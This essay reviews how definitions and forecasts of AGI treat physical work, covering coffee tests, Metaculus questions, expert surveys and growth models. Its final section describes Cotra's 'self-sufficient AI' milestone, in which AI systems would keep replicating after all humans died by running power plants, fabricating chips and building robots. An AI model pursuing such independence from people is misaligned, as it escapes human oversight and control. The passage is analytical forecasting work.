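where *α* is the amount of computing power it takes to replace one unit of human work. A task with a high *α* is expensive to automate. Bara assumes that *α* is much higher for physical tasks than for cognitive ones, because of Moravec's paradox. For at least some physical tasks, he assumes that *α* is infinite, so that no amount of computing power would ever replace a person. He also assumes that some of these tasks are bottlenecks. This means that if the economy is to grow without limit, either people must do more and more of the task, or an extra hour of it must become more and more valuable.

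To work out what follows, Bara uses a standard formula for the economy's output:

*output = A × (cognitive work)^(1−β) × (physical work)^β*

Here *A* is general productivity, and *β* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much output depends on physical work. Suppose computers have taken over all the cognitive work and people do all the physical work. In a version where the productivity gains come from making physical workers more effective, the growth rate of output is then

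*(1−β) × growth of computing power + β × (growth of the workforce + growth of workers' productivity)*

If *β* is 0.5 and computing power grows by 20% a year while nothing else changes, the economy grows by 10% a year. METR mentions that some people define AGI by this effect, 10% growth in world GDP. In this model, the economy could reach that rate without robots. Better tools for physical workers would also help, and Bara suggests that investing in things like exoskeletons might pay off more than buying more computing power.

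The model also implies that workers keep a fixed share of income. If markets are competitive, employers pay workers the value that an extra hour of work adds, and under this formula total wages are a fraction *β* of output, however large the economy becomes. As a rough estimate, we could set *β* to 0.54, the share of US wages that goes to jobs people can't do from home. Workers would then receive just over half of all income, whereas in Restrepo's model they would eventually receive almost none. With a fixed workforce, wages would grow as fast as the economy. But all the pay would be for physical work, so a translator, for example, would have to switch to a job like roofing.

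The growth formula holds for as long as people do the physical work, whether that is five years or forever, so it does not require any task to be impossible to automate. Workers' permanent share depends on that stronger assumption. Bara says that if *α* is very large but finite, computers eventually take over the physical work as well, and workers' share still falls to zero, just later than in Restrepo's model. The only other way he finds to keep people in physical work indefinitely is to assume that the world's computing power stops growing before there is enough of it to replace them.

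Bara gives an example with finite costs in which computers take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. These dates are not usable as forecasts. He puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but the example has 10²² operations available per year, and a year has about 32 million seconds. Correcting this alone would let computers do all the cognitive work from the start and all the physical work after about 6 years. The example also has only half a million workers to replace, and a workforce the size of America's would delay the takeover of physical work by nearly three decades.

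There seems to be little reason for *α* to be infinite for most physical tasks. Bara suggests that energy or the need to react in real time might impose fundamental limits. But when a person clears a table by teleoperating a robot arm, the controller is a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts and reacts fast enough. This is good reason to think that a finite amount of computation is enough for any task a teleoperator can do. The argument doesn't cover tasks that no existing robot body can do, and the model can't represent these separately because computing power is its only requirement for automation. A shortage of robots could keep people in physical jobs for years after the controllers were ready, but the model could represent this only by treating the computation as more expensive than it is.

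The fixed share for workers also depends on the formula for output. When *β* is 0.5, doubling the amount of cognitive work raises output by about 41%, even if nobody does any more physical work. That seems too high for an industry like housebuilding, where doubling the number of architects would not produce many more houses if the number of builders stayed the same. Bara notes that workers' share need not stay constant under other formulas. If cognitive work is a better substitute for physical work than his formula implies, workers' share shrinks toward zero even without robots. If it is a worse substitute, the system that is perfect at remote work raises output for a while, but growth then stalls because the number of people who can do physical work is limited. Those people would collect nearly all the income until someone built robots that could do their jobs.

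## Definitions and tests that require physical tasks

The first known definition of AGI was also about work, much of it in mines, factories and armies. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, feared an arms race between countries that could automate weapons production. He defined AGI as systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include running a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle.

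Some of this is desk work, but a pilot controls an airplane much as a brain controls a body. Soldiers and miners also need intelligence on the spot, for example when a door jams or a tunnel floods. Gubrud wrote about replacing "human brains", so the definition seems to require controllers for physical work but not the machinery. The imaginary expert would probably not qualify, because it crushes glasses even though its arm works well. Separately from the definition, Gubrud predicted that replacing brains with computers would lead to fully automated military production, which would require machinery as well as controllers.

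### From conversation to coffee

In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) argued that Turing's typed conversation left out too much of what people can do. He proposed a "Total Turing Test", in which a robot must do everything people can do in the real world, so well that nobody can tell its behavior from a person's. Turing had hidden the machine so that its looks wouldn't bias the judge. Harnad agreed that looks shouldn't count, but pointed out that hiding the machine also keeps the judge from seeing whether it can recognize and handle objects.

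Harnad wanted to know whether a machine has a mind, not whether it is an AGI. He compared a theory of the mind to a theory of motion. Countless wrong laws could describe some motions of some objects, but few would fit all motions. Similarly, there may be many ways to imitate conversation that have nothing to do with how minds work, and fewer ways to imitate everything a person does. This is a good reason to test physical behavior if the aim is to explain the human mind, but it matters less if the aim is only to know what a machine can do. Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, questioned the test even as a test for minds. Harnad also held that no behavior is evidence of a mind, which makes it hard to see why more behavior would help.

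French's *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000) argues that even Turing's typed test is too hard to be useful, because a strict judge would catch any machine that had not lived a human life in a humanlike body. French compared it to testing strength by asking people to lift a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who succeeded would certainly be strong, but nobody would succeed. The Total Turing Test is even harder. The coffee test avoids this problem because a robot could pass even if it made coffee in an obviously inhuman way.

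The coffee test began as Wozniak's prediction that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee", which he made in an interview quoted in Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007). He expected each robot to be good at a single task. He thought people spend 10 or 20 years learning what making coffee requires, and that nobody could simply program it.

J. Storrs Hall turned making coffee into a test for a 2009 workshop on measuring progress toward AGI, described in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary home whose owner has no special knowledge of robots. It has to knock, explain why it has come, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the owner's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Hall thought most 10-year-olds could do this in the vast majority of homes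 after about a week of demonstrations and practice.

In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022), the psychologist Gary Marcus offered Musk a $100,000 bet that there would be no AGI by 2029. One of the bet's five tasks was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. The others were understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing long programs without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win if a single system managed any three, so he could win with an AI that couldn't cook.

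In a later bet, made in December 2024, Marcus left out cooking. He and Brundage agreed on ten tasks that involve no physical action, partly because they didn't want the outcome to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. They also agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general intelligence. So Marcus regards cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen as good evidence of generality, but apparently not as a requirement for it.

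### Separating the controller from the body

All of these tests evaluate a controller and a body together. None of them specifies the strength or reach a robot would need, but the tasks give a rough idea of both.

| Test | What the controller must do | What the body must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total Turing Test | Everything that people do with words and objects | Everything that a human body does, without having to look human |
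| Coffee test | Find its way around, recognize supplies, work out an unfamiliar coffee maker, pour without spilling | Move between rooms, reach into cupboards, grip a cup, lift a full pot |
| Competent cook | The same for many dishes, while timing several at once and judging when food is done | Lift heavy pans, tolerate heat and steam, keep working for hours |

A machine with strong cognitive ability but poor dexterity would fail all three. A reader of Marcus's newsletter complained that Marcus could win his bet with Musk even if AGI existed, simply because nobody had built a dexterous enough robot.

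Teleoperation deals with much of this objection, because examiners can use it to check whether the robot's hand is good enough. If a person driving the same robot can't make the coffee either, the examiners should find a better robot or an easier task. For the coffee test, this seems fairer than dropping the physical task. The cook is a harder case, because driving a robot through a whole dinner service would exhaust the operator, who might then fail because of fatigue rather than a bad hand.

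The reverse is also possible, with an AI in charge and a person as the body. In December 2025, philh sent Claude Sonnet 4.5 photos of a London flat and followed its instructions for making coffee, as described in *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*. The model mistook a thermos mug for a French press, and cocoa powder for instant coffee, although a jar of instant coffee stood right next to the cocoa. It never asked for a general look around the kitchen, so it missed the kettle and had philh boil water in a saucepan. After a good deal of help, philh got a drinkable cup of coffee.

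Readers then tried other models in their own kitchens. One reported that GPT-5.5 took six minutes and made hardly any mistakes. Another said that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, failed badly. One of those two mistook another button for the power switch and advised reporting a working espresso machine as broken. These were single trials in different homes, so they can't show which model is best, but they show that a model can make mistakes in a kitchen that have nothing to do with gripping objects.

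However, philh still controlled the fingers himself, so the experiment tested whether the model could recognize objects and decide what to do next, but not whether it could turn those decisions into movements. The imaginary expert, which fails only when it has to pick things up, might do very well on this test.

### Reasons to include physical tasks

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, argued in 2005 that an AI with human breadth should be able to do physical work, because people do. He proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He expected colleagues to say that the test was far too difficult, and answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces his sample of jobs, which includes paralegal and geographer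 but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide.

The argument is hard to reject if AGI means AI that can do what humans as a group can do. But no single person could do every job on the list. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), which favors Nilsson's test, admits that this makes the test a bit unfair, but answers that an AGI should be able to train itself in each job much faster than a person could. That answer is close to Shanahan's definition, which is based on the ability to learn tasks.

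People who accept Nilsson's goal don't always define AGI to match it. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) adopt the goal of systems that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. A few pages later, they describe the goal as human-level performance across "cognitive and intellectual abilities". Those abilities alone would not be enough for a roofer's helper, who also needs physical skill.

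Physical tasks are also worth including because they expose gaps that text can hide. A language model can write perfect instructions for making coffee because many people have written such instructions before, but in a real kitchen the coffee may be in a jar marked "rice". Hall argued that the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them", whereas an ordinary AI benchmark supplies the problem. Marcus was similarly worried about rare situations, and thought a household robot would need much more general intelligence than a self-driving car because homes vary more than roads.

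But philh found several such gaps with a phone camera. Unfamiliar surroundings matter more than a robot for exposing bad planning or poor object recognition. Only a physical test can show that a controller squeezes too hard or fails to detect that a cup is slipping. How much these failures matter depends on whether handling objects is part of general intelligence, so the argument from hidden gaps can't settle that question by itself.

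The word "general" may also lead people to credit a machine with abilities that nobody has tested. A hospital manager who reads that AGI has arrived, for example, might reasonably expect robots that can lift patients. A person who passes the bar exam can almost certainly make coffee too, so the exam doesn't need to test that. But Melanie Mitchell warns in Scientific American that a machine with a good score on a human exam can't necessarily do what a person with that score could do. She also thinks that names affect how people think about these systems, and recalls that some of the founders of AI wanted to call their field "complex information processing".

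Requiring physical skill would prevent that mistake but could cause the opposite one. If the definition of AGI required cooking, an accountant might read that AGI was still far away and conclude that their job was safe, even though a machine could already do all of it.

Mitchell's history of the term gives some support to those who want definitions of AGI to include physical tasks again. She says the term became popular among researchers who felt that their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, and who wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. If definitions then dropped physical tasks because robots kept struggling with objects, AGI went through the same kind of narrowing that its supporters had complained about.

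Morris and colleagues say that Shane Legg and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularized the term "AGI" from 2001, using it to mean the ability to do *cognitive* tasks that people can typically do. According to MIRI, Goertzel later helped to propose the coffee test and a test in which a robot earns a university degree by attending classes. These physical tests are compatible with the cognitive definition if they are ways to find out whether a machine has general intelligence, rather than part of what the term means.

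### Objections to physical tests

A specialized machine might pass a physical test without being an AGI. In 1958, Allen Newell and colleagues thought that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect, but computers later beat the best players without becoming generally intelligent. MIRI's physical example is the self-driving car, which an AI scientist in the 1960s might have taken as a sign of AGI, not foreseeing that Google would map almost every road in advance.

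Hall replied that nobody would bother to cheat at the coffee test. Programming a robot by hand for every kitchen would cost far more than building a coffee maker into the robot, so the only economical way to pass is to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. Hall underestimates how much a company might spend to be the first to pass a famous test. A better safeguard is to choose the chores after the developers have finished the system. A robot trained only to make coffee would then have to change a duvet cover. Another safeguard is to treat the physical test as necessary but not sufficient, so that a robot that could make coffee but couldn't follow a novel would not count as an AGI.

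Making coffee in a stranger's house requires intelligence, even if it seems easy to us, because it means working out where things are and how an unfamiliar machine works. A task isn't a mark of intelligence just because most people can do it. Almost everyone can digest food, but digestion works the same way in a stranger's house as at home, and nobody thinks an AGI should be able to do it.

This reply is stronger for improvising than for dexterity. A squirrel can judge a jump between two thin branches, but few people would call it generally intelligent. Harnad himself noted that many species can move and handle things without language. Someone who wants to include pouring steadily as well as finding the kettle therefore has to rely on the argument that the range of human abilities includes physical work.

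### What physical tests assume about robots

A definition of AGI can require a physical task without predicting how hard robotics will be. If good controllers follow within months of cognitively general AI, the requirement will delay the label by only a few months. If they take 30 years, the requirement will stop people from announcing in the meantime that a machine can do everything a person can. Leaving out physical skill doesn't require a prediction either, as long as the people using the definition don't assume that robots will follow.

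People who propose physical tests often make forecasts too, but one can accept the tests without the forecasts. Wozniak said robots would never make coffee, while Hall made the same task a milestone he hoped robots would reach. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Embodied Intelligence from Physical Simulators and World Models*, call robotics an essential part of the path toward general intelligence. But they define AGI by human cognitive abilities, so their claim is about how to build AGI, not what it must be able to do.

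Harnad's forecast supports the idea that robotics would follow from general cognitive ability. He doubted that a machine could pass even the typed test unless it had a robot's abilities, at least in latent form. He thought that without some direct experience of objects, its words would be like dictionary entries that refer only to other entries. If he was right, a machine that could converse like a person would already have much of what a robot's controller needs.

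Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025. This doesn't prove Harnad wrong, because he had in mind a conversation that could last a lifetime. But GPT-4.5 had learned about objects largely from text, and it wasn't known for skill at controlling a robot arm. Convincing conversation now seems to be weak evidence that a machine could handle physical objects such as a coffee pot.

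## Forecasting questions with and without a robotics criterion

The forecasting site Metaculus runs two questions about when AI will become general, and only one of them requires physical skill. The gap between their forecast dates was more than five and a half years in October 2025 and just over three years a year later. Neither figure measures how long forecasters expect robotics to lag behind cognitive AI, because the questions differ in much more than the robotics requirement.

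### The two Metaculus questions

The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020. The harder one, which drops the word "weakly", opened that August. People who follow these forecasts often call them the weak and strong AGI questions. Both require a single system to pass four tests.

| | Weak question | Strong question |
| --- | --- | --- |
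| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges do their best to unmask the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | SAT mathematics at the 75th percentile of students, and 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | An average of 90% on exam questions from many subjects |
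| Other mental skill | Learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play | 90% of interview-level programming problems solved at the first attempt |
| Physical skill | None | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent |

The strong question also has harder mental tests. The weak question's tests should be easy for a typical college-educated person, while the strong question's tests only have to be possible for some people. Few people could average 90% on its exams, which range from law to physics. Dan Hendrycks, whose definition of AGI leaves out motor skill, helped create both the exam questions and the programming problems.

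Metaculus has also made the strong question slightly easier since it opened. An older version required at least 75% in every subject as well as the 90% average. The version that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* copied in March 2026 requires only the average.

The imaginary expert that can do every remote job but crushes glasses would easily meet the weak question's criteria. It would probably fail the strong question's criteria, because a system that can't pick up a wineglass without crushing it is unlikely to be able to fit the suspension on a model car.

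### What the model car requires

A Metaculus question on AGI requires "general robotic capabilities" of the kind that would let a system build a 1:8 model of a Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 Formula One car, by itself from instructions written for people. The model is about half a meter long.

The system has to assemble the model "when equipped with appropriate actuators". Its developers can attach whatever arms and hands they like, so a bad gripper doesn't count against it, and the criterion mostly tests the controller. But somebody still has to make hands that can turn the model's smallest screws, and if that takes a long time, the criterion will be met later for reasons that have little to do with AI.

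Metaculus requires only one demonstration and sets no time limit, budget or maximum number of failures, so a robot that took a month and succeeded on its fiftieth attempt would seem to pass. Such a robot would be too slow and unreliable for factory work. A health ministry could also learn almost nothing from the date about when robots could help care-home aides, since one robot in one laboratory would meet the criterion. The robot can stay at a workbench, and its developers can rehearse with the same kit for a year, whereas the coffee test and Marcus's cook involve an unfamiliar kitchen. The word "general" ought to rule out a robot that can build only one kit, but one demonstration probably could not show whether the robot can build others.

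Finally, a single unified system has to pass all four tests. Metaculus says the system shouldn't be a collection of specialized programs and should be able, for example, to report its progress and name objects while it builds the car. If one company had the best chatbot and another had a robot that could build any model kit, the question would stay open until somebody combined them. It isn't clear whether a general model that leaves the finger movements to a separate controller would count. That will matter less if OpenAI is right that general-purpose models can control robots directly.

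The question can also resolve without anyone building the car, if the developers state confidently and credibly that their system could pass, or if a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it could. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting what companies will announce and how a committee will vote.

### How far apart the dates are

The gap between the two questions' medians has shrunk a great deal. At the end of October 2022, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one, according to Hadshar, who wrote up a 2022 forecasting tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute. The other rows of the table come directly from Metaculus.

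| Date of the forecast | Weak question | Strong question | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | About 12 years |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | About 68 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | About 38 months |

Nearly all the narrowing between October 2025 and October 2026 came from the strong question, whose median moved by 31 months, while the weak question's moved by six weeks.

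That may not reflect growing confidence in robots, because the strong question's date had moved much later shortly before. In February 2025, Metaculus showed a median of 4 April 2030. By the end of October 2025, the median had moved more than three years later, and by October 2026 it was back in 2030. About 300 people joined the question between February and October 2025, so some of the movement in that period may have come from new forecasters rather than from people changing their minds.

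The medians also hide a lot of uncertainty. For October 2026, Metaculus gives these quartiles, meaning the dates by which forecasters put the probability at 25% and 75%:

| | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak question | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
| Strong question | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |
| Gap | 18 months | 38 months | 83 months |

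Depending on which column one reads, the gap is a year and a half or nearly seven years.

The first date in the table had already passed when Metaculus published the table. Some forecasters may not have updated their answers. But the date can also make sense, because the official date on the strong question, and presumably on the weak one, is when developers first publicly described the successful system, even if the judges accept it much later. Forecasters may have thought there was a 25% chance that a good enough system had existed since September but nobody had run the tests.

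### Why the gap doesn't measure robotics

The two questions differ in their tests of conversation, knowledge and programming as well as in the model car, so the gap between them doesn't measure only the expected lag in robotics. The knowledge and programming tests probably no longer matter much, since leading models now do far harder things in both areas, but the two-hour conversation might. A judge who wants to unmask a chatbot can ask for something its developer has forbidden, or notice that it knows too much and types too fast. To pass, a model would have to pretend to be an ordinary person, and AI companies have little reason to train one to do that. If forecasters expect that nobody will arrange such a test until 2030, the strong question could have a late date even if robots were already building model cars.

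The weak question has similar problems. Its rules allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, but companies train their models on much of the internet and seldom publish a list of what they used. The question may therefore stay open long after systems have the abilities it was meant to test, because nobody can show that a system met the rules.

Forecasts also depend on who answers, perhaps more than on whether the question includes a robot. The 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes used almost the same criteria as the strong question, with a two-hour Turing test, questions across many fields and interview-level programming problems, but it had the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The tournament's experts gave a median of 2046, and its superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on shorter-term questions, gave 2060. Both dates are later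 than the Metaculus median that day for the version with a robot, which was 2040. They should have been earlier if the robot were the main obstacle. Only about 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answered, but the superforecasters' 20-year difference from Metaculus is hard to attribute to the small sample.

Some forecasters probably don't answer the question as written. Metaculus lists it under the title "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?", and forecasters could easily enter a date for AGI as they understand it without thinking about model cars. Their dates might be too late, because a system could pass all four tests and still fall short of what they mean by AGI. A play-money market on Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance of roughly that outcome at 76% in April 2026. Very few people had bet on it, so the number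 means little, but the market does show that readers of the criteria can find them too easy.

Even if everyone answered both questions carefully, the difference between two medians need not be the median difference. Suppose a forecaster thinks three futures are equally likely:

| | Weak question | Strong question | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future A | 2027 | 2035 | 8 years |
| Future B | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
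| Future C | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year |

The medians are 2028 and 2035, which are seven years apart. Yet this forecaster thinks the lag will most likely be one year.

Combining medians from different questions can be misleading. A third Metaculus question concerns the time between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, and in October 2026 its median was 28.1 months. Adding that to the weak question's median puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the strong question's median. The mismatch is probably due to the difference in respondents, since only 357 people answered the superintelligence question and about 1,900 answered the strong one, rather than to forecasters expecting a superintelligence that can't build a model car.

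### A 69-year gap that isn't about robots

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, found an even larger gap between two questions that both cover physical work. On average, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116.

The 2047 date already includes physical work such as plumbing, so the extra 69 years can't be explained as the time needed to automate physical work after cognitive work. AI Impacts, the project that runs the survey, defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" meant that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. If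 machines can do every task a plumber does, it seems they could do the plumber's job. The two dates should therefore be close together, and the date for occupations should if anything be earlier, since some tasks don't belong to any occupation.

One possible explanation is that respondents took full automation of labor to include adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) interprets the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The definition doesn't support that reading, because it covers only what machines *could* be built to do. But people answering a long survey may well have imagined hospitals and building sites without workers, which would come much later than the first machine that could do the work.

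The wording probably matters too. "Every task" may make people think of the short exercises that AI researchers give their systems, while "any occupation" makes them think of surgeons and roofers. If so, part of the 69-year gap reflects doubts about robots that the word "task" didn't bring to mind, though the survey can't show how large a part. Researchers gave a 10% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2027 and of all occupations being automatable by 2037, a gap of only ten years.

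Earlier editions of the survey had the same discrepancy. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covered the first edition, reported a median answer of 100 years for full automation of labor and about 45 years for all tasks. In 2022 the dates were 2164 for full automation and 2060 for all tasks, 104 years apart. AI Impacts calls the two ideas conceptually similar, and said of the 2023 results that the questions got very different answers "as always". Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining the answers to both questions and showing the range, so that nobody takes either date alone as the researchers' forecast.

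These dates are now mostly of historical interest. AI Impacts has published a newer edition based on answers from late 2024, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title ends with "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Some of that edition is already outdated too. Todd (2026) points out in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

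### A panel that leaves physical work out

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a group of AI experts and superforecasters called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI and, unlike Metaculus, gave a definition that explicitly excludes physical work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

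1. In every primarily non-physical occupation, in all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks they do.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labor.

This definition excludes a nurse's whole job, including the paperwork, because the job is mainly physical. It includes an architect's job, except for walking around a building site. The imaginary expert would count as an AGI if it were sold at a reasonable price.

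The panel forecast whether more than half of its members would *agree*, before 2100, that such a system existed, rather than forecasting its arrival directly. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it overstates the experts' confidence. Their overall probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%). An overall probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is midway between the 50% they gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, which suggests a date of around 2057.

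The institute's panel expects AGI in the 2050s, even though its definition requires no physical skill, while the Metaculus forecasters expect a system that can build a model car to arrive in 2030. The robotics criterion clearly doesn't account for most of the difference. The institute's definition is far stricter in other respects, since an AI could pass every test on Metaculus and still be unable to do a tax lawyer's job for a week. The institute also chose its panel, whereas anyone with an account can answer on Metaculus. And the panel answered several months earlier, in a year when AI was advancing very quickly.

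The panel has often underestimated the speed of cognitive progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd, a panel member, forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but the score had reached 94% by September.

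This is a good reason to expect cognitive AGI earlier than the panel did, but not to expect robots earlier, because all of these misses were about software and mathematics. If the forecasts about robots turn out to be roughly right and the ones about cognitive work far too late, the lag between cognitive AGI and capable robots will be longer than the forecasts implied.

### Scenarios that combine thinking and dishwashing

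The institute's other well-known forecast has the opposite problem, because it combines cognitive and physical progress in a single choice among three scenarios for how far AI might have advanced by the end of 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of scenarios with economists and other groups.

| Scenario | Cognitive ability | Physical ability |
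| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student; does half of freelance programming jobs that take a day | Unloads the dishwasher in some homes |
| Moderate | Does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days | Does the dishes as fast as a person; drives a taxi anywhere a person can |
| Rapid | Surpasses all freelance programmers and paralegals; writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | Helps in any home or factory in the world |

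These scenarios describe AI's capabilities, not its adoption, and they count an ability only if AI can match people on cost and reliability. That is a much better standard for physical work than a single demonstration. Economists on average put a 61.4% probability on the moderate or rapid scenario.

Karger and colleagues told respondents that they might expect slow progress in some abilities and faster progress in others, and asked them to choose the scenario that fitted best overall. Someone who expects excellent programs but poor robots in 2030 therefore has to average the two somehow. Because the answer doesn't reveal whether a person chose "rapid" for the part about paralegals or the part about factories, the 61.4% figure can't be read as the chance of robots that wash dishes as fast as people.

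Each scenario combines cognitive ability with robotics, so nobody can vote for one without the other. This makes it easy to assume that robotics will keep pace with cognitive ability, though the scenarios don't predict that. AI's progress in mathematics has already begun to separate the two, since proving theorems doesn't make a robot better at physical tasks such as holding a plate. In the slow scenario, AI "rarely" finds new solutions to difficult problems, but that stopped being true of mathematics in 2026, four years before the scenario's date.

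Soon after the panel's first report, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, and that offering it as the minimum could push people's answers upward. Robots are one of its examples. In the full text of the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, though slowly, in a consistent environment and with occasional human help. At the time, Metaculus forecasters didn't expect robots that could do various household chores until mid-2032. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less progress than the slow scenario could still choose it as the best match, and that some respondents thought the world had already reached it.

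A second complaint in the same post led the institute to correct the wording of its report in December 2025. The institute had reported that experts saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one, but it had asked them what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The answers weren't probabilities, because someone almost certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as someone who only slightly favored that number.

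### The AI Futures Project's milestone

The forecasters with some of the earliest dates also leave robots out. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario "AI 2027", tracks a milestone it calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that this milestone would arrive before 2028. The update at one point describes the AI as better than top experts at "virtually all tasks", without the word "cognitive", but elsewhere explains it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. A reader who saw only the shorter description could easily think the forecast covered physical work such as plumbing.

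They also expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development much. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather keep its AI and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. They changed their forecast mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI.

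Lifland and colleagues get their dates by extrapolating trends such as how well AI judges which experiments to run, how much faster employees say AI makes them, and how much of Anthropic's research AI can do. None of these trends depends on physical skill, so even if their forecast were exactly right, we still wouldn't know when a robot will first be able to wash dishes competently.

The weak Metaculus question's median, September 2027, also looks odd beside the dates from Lifland and colleagues. It is for a machine that can do school mathematics, play an old video game and hold a conversation, yet they think an AI able to do all white-collar work may well exist only a few months later. The easiest way to reconcile the two is to suppose that forecasters on the weak question are waiting for someone to organize a Turing test, not for AI to improve. If so, the 38 months between the Metaculus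 medians start from a date that is a poor indicator of cognitive ability, and end when a robot can build a model car, which it has to do only once.

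## Proposals to track cognitive and physical milestones separately

Forecasting how long robotics will lag behind cognitive AI requires a clear milestone for each. Some researchers would therefore replace the single AGI threshold with several narrower ones. Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence that definitions matter more the closer people think powerful AI is. If someone expects it within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast.

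### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed a milestone that includes physical work. A population of AI systems is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after all humans suddenly died. The population includes its physical infrastructure, such as chips, power plants and robots.

Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to use robots to repair their power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To multiply, they could at first compress themselves into smaller models so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but Cotra expects such savings to run out. They would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centers and power plants. Over time they would also need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.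 An AI with expert knowledge but poor physical skill, like the imaginary expert that crushes glasses, could write an excellent maintenance plan for a power plant but couldn't replace a burned-out transformer.

Self-sufficiency doesn't require every physical skill, though. For example, AI that could sustain itself without people wouldn't need to be able to help them dress. Self-sufficiency might not even require good robots. In a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems might direct laboratory work that leads to tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Self-sufficient AI could then arrive before a robot that can clear a kitchen table, so a health ministry planning for care-home aides should forecast a different milestone.

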